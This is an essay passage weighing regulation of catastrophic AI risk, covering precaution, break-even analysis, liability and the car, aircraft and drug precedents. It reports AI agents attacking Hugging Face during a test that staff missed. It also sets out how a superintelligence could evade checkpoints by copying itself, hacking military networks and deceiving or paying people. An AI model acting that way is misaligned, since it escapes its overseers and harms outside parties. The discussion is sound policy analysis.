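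Nvidia also lobbies against export limits. In January 2025 it publicly attacked a Biden administration rule restricting where companies could sell advanced chips, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and related commitments. Huang argued against the restriction in Washington, and in July the administration said it would allow the sales again. Such restrictions are easier to justify if AI seems dangerous, so Nvidia has a reason to make AI sound ordinary.

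Nvidia still faces a legal problem over exports. In November 2026 California's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company's chips or confidential information had reached China and what it had told investors, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). An open investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, but it gives Nvidia another reason to stay on good terms with the federal government. Axios describes Huang as influential with the Trump administration, and his view of catastrophic risk matches the president's. If critics apply capture theory to 2026, it fits Nvidia at least as well as it fits Anthropic.

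Huang's accusation that companies want relief from the law also applies to him. In December 2025, he said state-by-state regulation would bring the AI industry to a halt. He was asking for relief from state laws, some of which already existed.

Huang's answer is that unsafe products would hurt Nvidia. This has some merit, because if AI agents kept attacking other companies, customers would buy less AI and therefore fewer chips. The agent safety platform Nvidia launched in September 2026 is consistent with that concern, but it is also a product. One of its two parts, Sentry, monitors agents from outside and runs on Nvidia's data processing units. Hong points out that more spending on security against rogue agents would increase demand for chips. Huang has suggested that some frightening talk about AI generates business for cybersecurity firms, and Nvidia now has a similar business.

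Nvidia's interest in protecting its sales also addresses only some of the danger. A series of small AI accidents would reduce sales, and the company could respond. A rare, very large disaster would not affect sales until it was too late, and Nvidia's shareholders would bear only a small part of the damage. The same is true of Anthropic and every other company in the industry.

Alexander's replies also apply to the dismissals. People with no chips to sell reject the high estimates too, including Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton. LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover long before he had his own company, although he worked for Meta at the time. And Nvidia, which took part in the private share placement alongside Anthropic's listing, would be foolish to encourage carelessness at a company it partly owns. If such points clear Amodei of inventing the danger, they also clear Huang of inventing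 his doubts. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises enthusiasts and alarmists alike for proclaiming the technology's awesome power. Huang's talk of countries being left behind is also a sales pitch.

### How much a statement reveals about belief

A statement is good evidence of what someone believes if they would have been unlikely to make it without believing it. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose a listener starts at even odds that a speaker believes a warning. She updates by comparing how likely he would be to give the warning if he believed it with how likely he would be if he didn't. The probabilities in this table are all invented for illustration.

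| Speaker | Chance of speaking if he believes it | Chance of speaking if he doesn't | Chance that he believes it, given that he spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who profits from the warning | 0.80 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Employee who resigns and loses money | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% |
| The same employee, if fame is a strong temptation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% |

For the executive, the calculation is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60). His warning barely changes the listener's mind because he would probably have given it even if he didn't believe it. The first number for the employee is only 0.30 because most employees who believe the warning don't resign over it. But hardly anyone resigns and loses money over a danger he thinks is imaginary, so a warning from an employee who resigns is much more informative. The third row shows how far this conclusion depends on the smallest number, which is also the hardest to estimate.

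A chip executive who dismisses the danger is in much the same position as the executive in the first row. If he would dismiss it with probability 0.9 when he believed it was negligible and 0.7 when he didn't, his dismissal raises the probability that he believes it is negligible only from 50% to 56%. His statements are better evidence of his beliefs when they could cost him money. Feldman's support for some regulation and Huang's remark that a company with an unsafe product should pause reveal more about what the two men believe than anything they said against the warnings.

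These percentages are estimates of whether a speaker believes what he says, not of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Coxon could be completely sincere and still be wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists. Surveys had already found a great many believers in the field, so his sincerity should change a well-informed listener's estimate of the danger very little.

A bad motive doesn't make a claim false. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone. Self-interest and real danger coincided in the case of CFCs. When DuPont agreed to stop making them, it was already developing substitutes that it could sell once governments had banned the cheaper originals. Economists have cited the ban as a case of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which people who profit from a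 regulation and people with moral reasons both support it. CFCs were nonetheless destroying the ozone layer.

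## The case for acting before harm is proven, and its critics

Governments have to choose an AI policy before anyone knows who is right about the danger, and doing nothing is one of the choices. Huang advised the G20 officials to regulate actual harm and leave hypothetical harm alone. The opposite advice is called the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proven the harm. Some of these rules demand far more than others.

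### The weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off "cost-effective measures" merely because scientists are still unsure. The government can still decline to act because the threat is minor or the measure costs too much. The declaration concerns the environment, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. Huang's advice, if he means it literally, conflicts with even this weak version, because scientists are not yet certain about hypothetical harms.

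The strong version comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It doesn't require the threat to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so an AI company would have to show that a model was safe before going ahead.

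Most countries already apply the strong version to new medicines, so it is not absurd. But a drug company can run a clinical trial, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for superintelligence. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI law, concludes that a strict burden of proof would prohibit the most transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Some of the people giving the warnings would welcome that, but Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and his plan is much closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement.

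### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls the weak versions unobjectionable but argues that the strong one gives no guidance, because every side of a decision carries risks. Applied consistently, he writes, it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

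One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A proposed rule to tighten the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Some economists put the effect at one death for every $7 million spent, in which case the rule could kill almost 30 people a year. The link is disputed, and a more careful estimate of $15 million per death gives about 13. Higher water bills might also drive some households to private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. A regulator who must avoid every possible risk to health could neither adopt the rule nor reject it.

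Strict testing of medicines raises the same problem. It protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and fear new dangers more than familiar ones. People can easily picture a terrorist using a chatbot to make a weapon, but if a patient dies in 2035 because AI research slowed down in 2027, nobody will know that the slowdown was the cause.

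Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on the two sides of a decision are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* compares offshore oil drilling, which it says risks catastrophe, with saving energy, which it says carries no appreciable risk. The Wingspread statement also asks for a study of all the alternatives, including no action, so its signatories did not mean to ignore the risks of precaution, though they didn't explain how to weigh them. Sunstein's objection shows that someone has to compare the risks on both sides, but not which risks are greater.

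### A narrower principle for catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends special precautions against worst-case scenarios when the possible outcomes are catastrophic, rather than waiting for proof of harm. He calls this the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. He defends it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count, and because politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs and much later benefits. He also cautions that removing the worst case sometimes causes more serious problems than it solves.

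*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a version of this principle to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the threat. Sunstein himself is more hesitant. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.

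The maximin rule lets people decide without probabilities by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second looks wiser. Gardiner, who adapts the idea from John Rawls, would use the rule only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, people care little about the gains they would give up, and the threat is realistic.

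AI arguably meets the first two conditions. On the third, Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". That is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against letting outside evaluators into AI companies, which would sacrifice very little of those gains. Whether the third condition holds depends on the proposed precaution, so the maximin rule can't settle in general whether to regulate AI.

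### When precaution pays

A government willing to use rough numbers can compare a precaution's cost with the harm it should prevent. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without the precaution, *L* the loss the catastrophe would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* the precaution's cost.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the chance of catastrophe falls to *p* × (1 − *r*), so the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, plus the certain cost *C*. The precaution pays if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

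*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The break-even value of *p* is therefore *C* / (*r* × *L*). A measure that costs $200 billion and removes 20% of the risk of a $50 trillion catastrophe is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, because 20% of $50 trillion is $10 trillion, and $200 billion is 2% of that. If the measure removes only 2% of the risk, the chance has to be above 20%. The table gives the break-even chance for other costs, with the loss still at $50 trillion.

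| Cost of the measure | Break-even *p* if it removes 20% of the risk | Break-even *p* if it removes 2% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| $20 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| $200 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $2 trillion | 20% | never pays |

All these inputs are invented. A loss of $50 trillion is a little under half of what the world produces in a year, so it stands for a terrible disaster that most people survive. The formula also assumes that a government should spend up to the expected loss, but many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster of that size.

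Because the formula multiplies *p* by *r*, a tenfold disagreement about how well a measure works matters as much as a tenfold disagreement about the danger. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If one thinks a slowdown would remove a fifth of the risk, she should value it at $1 trillion. If the other thinks it would remove only a hundredth, he should value it at $50 billion and oppose paying $200 billion for it. Amodei did not back the 2023 pause because he thought nobody could have used the extra time, which amounts to claiming that *r* was close to zero.

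Some policies can be judged without settling *p*. The middle half of the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave answers from 1% to 25%. Their question covered a different and vaguer event, but the range can serve as an illustration. Anyone whose estimate falls in that range should accept a $20 billion measure that removes a fifth of the risk, since it breaks even at 0.2%. The same people would split over a $200 billion measure. Sunstein recommends this sort of break-even analysis when people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. He also applies it against precaution, arguing that if a use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of at least $600 million, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities.

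Nearly all the famous numbers in the dispute, including Hinton's 10% and Huang's zero, are estimates of *p*. Hardly anyone publishes an estimate of *r*, although parts of it would be easier to study than *p*. For example, researchers could plant faults in a model and count how many outside evaluators find.

### Precautions that add risk

The formula so far leaves out Sunstein's main point, which is that precautions create risks of their own. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe that the measure adds, and *B* the value of the benefits it delays. The precaution then pays only if:

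(*p* × *r* − *a*) × *L* > *C* + *B*

A slowdown might add risk by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Setting aside the delayed benefits, suppose a $200 billion slowdown would cut the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If the rival's lead adds one percentage point back, the slowdown still prevents $500 billion of expected loss and is worth the money. If it adds 1.6 points, the slowdown only breaks even, and if it adds more than two, the slowdown makes a catastrophe more likely. Huang's warning to countries about being left behind could therefore be a reason against a slowdown even for someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate, if the rival's lead adds enough risk.

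Winter and Bullock take this possibility seriously. They doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. But the risk a slowdown adds must depend on its design. A short slowdown by companies well ahead of their rivals would add less risk than a long one by a single country with a narrow lead. The third step of Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, aims to reduce this added risk.

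Delayed medical benefits are easier to quantify. About 60 million people die each year. If AI medicine would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by one year would result in 600,000 more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save the same number of lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points. On the extremely optimistic assumption that AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would result in 60 million more deaths, and the required reduction would be 0.75 points. Zuckerberg was right in 2017 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. Whether it would lead to more deaths than it prevented depends on how much a year's delay would lower the chance of extinction, and someone who thinks it wouldn't lower it at all should agree with him.

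These calculations count only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In 1974 two economics papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision needs a stricter test than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. People who preserve it this year can still develop it next year, but they can't undo development. If they expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. Economists now call this option value, and it exists even for decision-makers who aren't risk-averse.

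Suppose a company can switch on a powerful new system now or in a year. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and brings a gain of 100, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and does permanent damage of 300. Switching it on now has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20, so on a simple calculation the company should go ahead. If the company waits, the gain shrinks to 90, but a year of testing reveals whether the system is dangerous. The company then switches it on only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72.

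The tests are unlikely to be perfect. If they catch half of the dangerous systems, waiting is worth 42, still more than the 20 from going ahead at once. If they catch none, waiting is worth only 12, and the company should go ahead. Waiting is better as long as the tests catch more than about 13% of dangerous systems. This supports Amodei's view that a pause is worthwhile only when researchers can learn something from it, but the example also shows that they may not need to learn much.

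Option value can also count against precaution. Sunstein warns that sometimes every option carries a risk of irreversible harm, and that regulation itself can cause such harm. A patient could die waiting for a treatment, or a country could lose a lead it never regains. Winter and Bullock point out that regulatory regimes also tend to stay in place once governments have committed to them.

They propose keeping the government's options open rather than the technology's. They want governments to hire experts, set up secure testing, collect information from AI companies and obtain flexible legal powers, while avoiding heavy restrictions for now. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and innovation would hardly suffer. The proposal would pass the break-even test on very modest assumptions about *p*, but it works only if nothing irreversible happens before the government uses its new powers.

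### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is an example, since a transport system had grown up around it by the time Patterson had his measurements.

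The Collingridge dilemma supports neither side by itself, since people who want early rules stress how hard it is to act late, while those who want to wait stress how little anyone knows early on. Collingridge thought society should favour decisions it could easily correct if they turned out wrong.

The best argument for waiting is that early rules often target the wrong danger. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. The government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Winter and Bullock also think heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. Similarly, an AI law written in 2019 in response to GPT-2 would presumably have dealt with fake news and spam,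 and would have been no help when agents attacked Hugging Face.

Knowledge also improves with time. Until 2023, official guidance allowed American regulators to consider deferring a decision if they lacked data, but added that delay has costs too. Sunstein argues that to judge whether a delay is worthwhile, regulators would need the very information they lack.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, opposes interventions such as restrictions on what AI companies can release. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections: such interventions restrict people because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at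 withstanding attacks and accidents through many smaller measures.

Resilience is a good response to cyberattacks, because faster repairs and better backups limit the damage regardless of who attacks. It would also be useful if fears of superintelligence were baseless. But a society has to survive a shock to recover from it, so resilience offers less protection against a permanent loss of control. The essay also concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

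### Whether anyone would notice in time

Many people who would rather wait also assume that there will be clear warning signs. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. On this view, an AI would have to pass several visible stages before it could threaten humanity, and people could intervene at each one.

A 2023 essay by the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues describes some of these stages. A superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, so it would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off, and people would have many chances to change course before then. It could kill large numbers directly only if it had access to the right weapons, which governments can refuse to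 build. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he had become worried about extinction himself, mainly through misuse.)

Swoboda and colleagues answer that most of these checkpoints come too late. They argue that a superintelligence could copy itself to many places, break into military networks, earn its own money on financial markets and persuade people to help it. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The answer also relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If the term means outperforming people at virtually everything, a superintelligence would get past almost any obstacle people put up, but this doesn't show that anyone can build one.

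The argument from Richards and his colleagues also has a gap. An AI that still needs human workers could pay or deceive them, so it wouldn't need their consent to its plans. A fully automated economy would arrive gradually, as thousands of companies each automated a little more to save money, without any of them deciding the future of humanity.

Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, more promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an uncontrollable "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". This advice is precautionary, although it is meant to reassure, because following it would mean stopping before the harm had occurred. Somebody would have to recognise the dangerous project and persuade every capable developer to leave it alone. Both steps may be difficult, since AI models sometimes develop abilities that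 their makers did not predict, and no leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports each side, because people discovered it, but the staff running the test missed it while it was happening.

Even a visible checkpoint is useful only if there is time to act on it. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months and a government needs two years to turn a warning into an enforceable rule, the ability will grow sixteenfold before the rule is in place. The warning therefore has to come when AI has about a sixteenth of the ability that would make it dangerous, and the people giving it will look foolish. If the ability doubles only every two years, the government can wait until AI has half that ability.

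Winter and Bullock argue that institutions are bad at reacting to exponential growth. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Recruiting experts and setting up secure tests also takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger before preparing will probably be too late.

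Any claim about how fast AI will improve is a forecast, and people who warn about AI have often named dates that were too early. If they are wrong again, waiting will have done little harm. But a government can't know in advance whether they are wrong, so it has good reason to prepare even if it holds back the rules. Anyone who wants to wait for checkpoints has especially good reason to support outside evaluators and incident reports, since without them AI may reach a checkpoint unnoticed.

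### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A weakness of the break-even formula is that almost any *p* will justify almost any *C* if *L* is large enough. If each of eight billion lives is valued at a modest $1 million, human extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, not counting future generations. A $200 billion measure that removes only 2% of the risk is then worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 0.125%. If a trillion possible descendants are included at the same value, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough.

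Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. A decision rule is flawed if anyone can exploit it by naming a bigger number.

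Winter and Bullock come close to this mistake. They say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" preparing for transformative AI, and that a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. A 5% chance isn't tiny, but AI is not the only possible catastrophe. Sunstein asks his readers to imagine a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. That society couldn't spend almost unlimited amounts on each one.

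One reply is that far-fetched possibilities exist on both sides. An AI law presumably has some minute chance of dooming humanity by preventing the invention that would have stopped a plague. Without evidence to tell them apart, such speculations roughly cancel out. Another reply is to ignore threats below some threshold of plausibility, as both Gardiner and Sunstein suggest. Any exact threshold is a little arbitrary, and it can be misleading, because people can divide one serious risk into a hundred small ones and dismiss each.

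The objection is also weaker than it seems against the warnings of 2026, because the chances in dispute are not tiny. No airline would fly a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), a short paper prompted by the debate about AI, states the ordinary safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Under that rule, Huang can't dismiss the catastrophe just by calling it hypothetical. He would need to show that its chance is extremely small, that the proposed measures would do almost nothing about it, or that they would do more harm than good.

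Pascal's mugger is relevant again to the second of those arguments. Someone may reasonably put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still have no idea whether a particular law would reduce that chance by a fifth or by a billionth. If the law's supporters can't explain how it would make a catastrophe less likely, the size of the catastrophe is a poor reason to pass it.

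## Existing law and liability compared with rules made in advance

Anyone proposing a new AI law has to explain what it would add to existing law. Huang thinks it would add very little. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it", he told Klein, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. At the G20 meeting, he said companies should "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely", as Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* reports.

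Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Huang's position depends on this argument. If Bessent is right, governments can ignore hypothetical harm because companies will take it into account when they might have to pay for it.

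### How liability makes a company careful

Courts act only after an accident, but liability can prevent accidents because companies know they may have to pay for the harm. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $2 million safety programme would cut the chance to 5%, and a $6 million programme would cut it to 3%. A company that has to pay for all the harm expects to lose $10 million with no programme, $7 million with the $2 million programme and $9 million with the $6 million programme. It therefore buys the $2 million programme, which is also the best choice for society.

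*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey by an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the general version. A company that spends *x* on care has a chance *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*, so the total expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, so it bears this whole cost and has an incentive to minimise it. The court needs to measure only the harm and doesn't need to know how the product works.

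Courts usually apply a negligence rule instead, under which a company pays only if it took less care than it should have. This can also lead companies to take the right amount of care, but the court has to work out what that amount was, and nobody yet knows what reasonable care would be for a superintelligence.

Another weakness of negligence law is that a company that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. As Shavell shows, it will therefore do too much of the risky activity. A careful driver, for example, will drive too many miles. By the same logic, negligence law might make an AI company train each model carefully but gives it little reason to train fewer models or train them more slowly.

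Courts learn from cases, and liability has already changed how one AI company behaves. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The following May a federal judge let the case proceed and treated the app as a product for some of the claims. By the end of November 2025, with more families suing and politicians threatening new laws, the company had stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Nobody had to predict the harm for this to happen, but the change came about 21 months after the boy's death. Learning this way is useful only if society can tolerate the first few cases.

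### When liability fails

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and advance rules: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability works worse than advance rules when the company can't pay or won't be sued, or when the regulator knows as much about the risk as the company does.

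Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. A $5 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion but the company's expected liability by at most $500 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

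A negligence rule gives companies a little more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a company faces $1 billion in expected liability, and an $800 million precaution would halve the risk. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $500 million, less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, if courts treat the precaution as due care, taking it removes the full $1 billion, so it is worth paying for. The company still has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion, however much harm the extra spending would prevent.

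A richer company has the same problem. Investors valued Anthropic at over $2 trillion when it listed, and a 1% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $20 billion, still only a fifth of the expected harm. Victims would collect far less than the full valuation, because most of it depends on expected future profits that would vanish after the disaster. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, notes that even a large firm can often do harm that is large relative to its assets. In the model, a company takes more care as the possible harm grows, but only until the harm reaches the value of its assets. A company worth $100 billion therefore has the same financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster as an equally likely $100 billion one.

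The company may also never face a suit. In the first example, if victims win their money only one time in five, the company expects to pay $2 million without a safety programme. It would lose money by spending $2 million on a programme that saves it $1 million. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a smaller AI disaster could also go largely uncompensated. Amodei, for example, worries about a botnet that takes over the internet. Most of the damage would be lost business, and American courts generally don't let strangers sue for purely financial losses caused by negligence.

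Shavell describes several remedies, but most are hard to apply to extreme risks. The government could tax a company an amount equal to the expected harm. For a disaster with a 1% chance of happening, the tax would be 1% of the damage, which the company may be able to pay even if it couldn't pay for all of it. In the AI example, that tax would be $100 billion, the company's entire value, and setting it would require agreement on the 1% estimate. Compulsory insurance works well when insurers can see what precautions a company takes and price them, but the $10 trillion harm in the example is more than the world's insurers collect in premiums in a year. The other remedies include criminal penalties, which usually require a guilty state of mind, and direct regulation.

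### What the companies know

Huang's best argument is that companies usually know much more about their models than officials do. A regulator who can't tell which companies are more dangerous has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's model, the safer companies then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. Liability avoids this because each company uses what it knows about its own product. It is also often cheaper to administer, because a court acts only when somebody has been harmed.

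This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for most products. The OpenAI staff running the July test did not know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the company could not act to stop them. Shavell finds that limited assets make companies less careful under liability, and that underestimating a risk makes them less careful still. A single standard also does less damage when the companies it covers are alike, and companies that build frontier models use similar methods. There are only a handful of them, so a regulator could get to know each one.

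In the model, if liability is weakened only moderately, the best policy is to combine it with regulation. The regulatory standard can then be lower than it would need to be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If a company's assets are tiny compared with the harm, liability adds nothing to regulation. This suggests that Huang and Bessent are largely right about ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or an agent that breaks into one company's computers, but wrong about catastrophes, where the harm is far beyond what any company could pay.

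### Cars

After telling the G20 officials to regulate only actual harm, Huang compared AI with cars, which, in Hong's paraphrase, became safer as they advanced. Cars did become safer, with US deaths per 100 million miles driven falling from about 24 in 1921 to about 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.2 in 2024.

Most of the first fall came before the federal government regulated car design. Engineers developed better brakes, tyres and safety glass, while states built better roads and licensed drivers. The death rate fell by an average of about 3.2% a year between 1921 and 1966 and about 2.6% a year afterwards, which looks like good evidence for Huang. But the rate was rising just before the law, from about 4.9 in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966, when nearly 51,000 people died.

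By then, liability had had little effect on car design. In 1916 a New York court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer, establishing that carmakers owed a duty to the people who used their cars. But carmakers could still argue that they had no duty to make a crash survivable. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1966, reasoning that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Another court rejected that reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors* in 1968, half a century after the Buick case, and most courts eventually followed it.

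The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set safety standards that every new car had to meet. The first ones, which applied from 1968, required seat belts and steering columns that collapse instead of impaling the driver. The death rate fell by about 40% in the ten years after the act, although lower speed limits after the 1973 oil crisis explain part of the drop.

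Economists have long disagreed about how much car safety standards reduced deaths. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that they had not reduced deaths at all, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Later studies mostly found that this effect was much smaller. The government's road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, over half of them through seat belts. But the agency was partly judging its own work, and it counted equipment that carmakers had fitted before anyone required it. The credit for seat belts is hard to divide. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but only about 14% of Americans in front seats wore a belt in 1983. About 90% do now, largely because states began to require it.

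The 1966 act also kept liability, so a carmaker that met a federal standard could still be sued under ordinary law. Shavell recommends this combination of rules and liability on the basis of his model. Huang accepts part of this approach. He told Klein that carmakers should face new rules if the existing ones are missing anything, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*.

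Cars are a fair example of waiting for actual harm before regulating, but about one and a half million Americans had died on the roads before Congress regulated car safety. Society could survive those deaths because each crash killed a few people and everyone else could learn from it.

### Aircraft and medicines

An American carmaker certifies its own cars as meeting the standards and can then sell them. An aircraft manufacturer must first satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For an airliner, any failure that would probably destroy the plane must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this because they know how often individual parts fail, but no one has comparable figures for an AI model.

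An advance rule such as aircraft certification is a poor safeguard if the company effectively inspects itself. The FAA left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees and approved the plane in 2017. Software that repeatedly pushed the nose down then contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Stricter inspection, however, can lengthen a process that usually takes five to nine years for a new type of aircraft. Boeing had planned to deliver its 777X in 2020 but later postponed it to 2027, partly because regulators examined it more closely after the crashes and partly because the plane had technical problems.

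American drug law once worked much as Huang recommends for AI. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required a test, so officials seized the medicine because the company had called it an "elixir" although it contained no alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, used that requirement to hold up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States.

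Delays in approving drugs have killed people as well. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs work, and Peltzman estimated that this more than halved the number of new drugs. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken at most about 56,000. By these estimates, the agency had been too slow, and hiring more staff fixed much of the problem without lowering the standard of proof.

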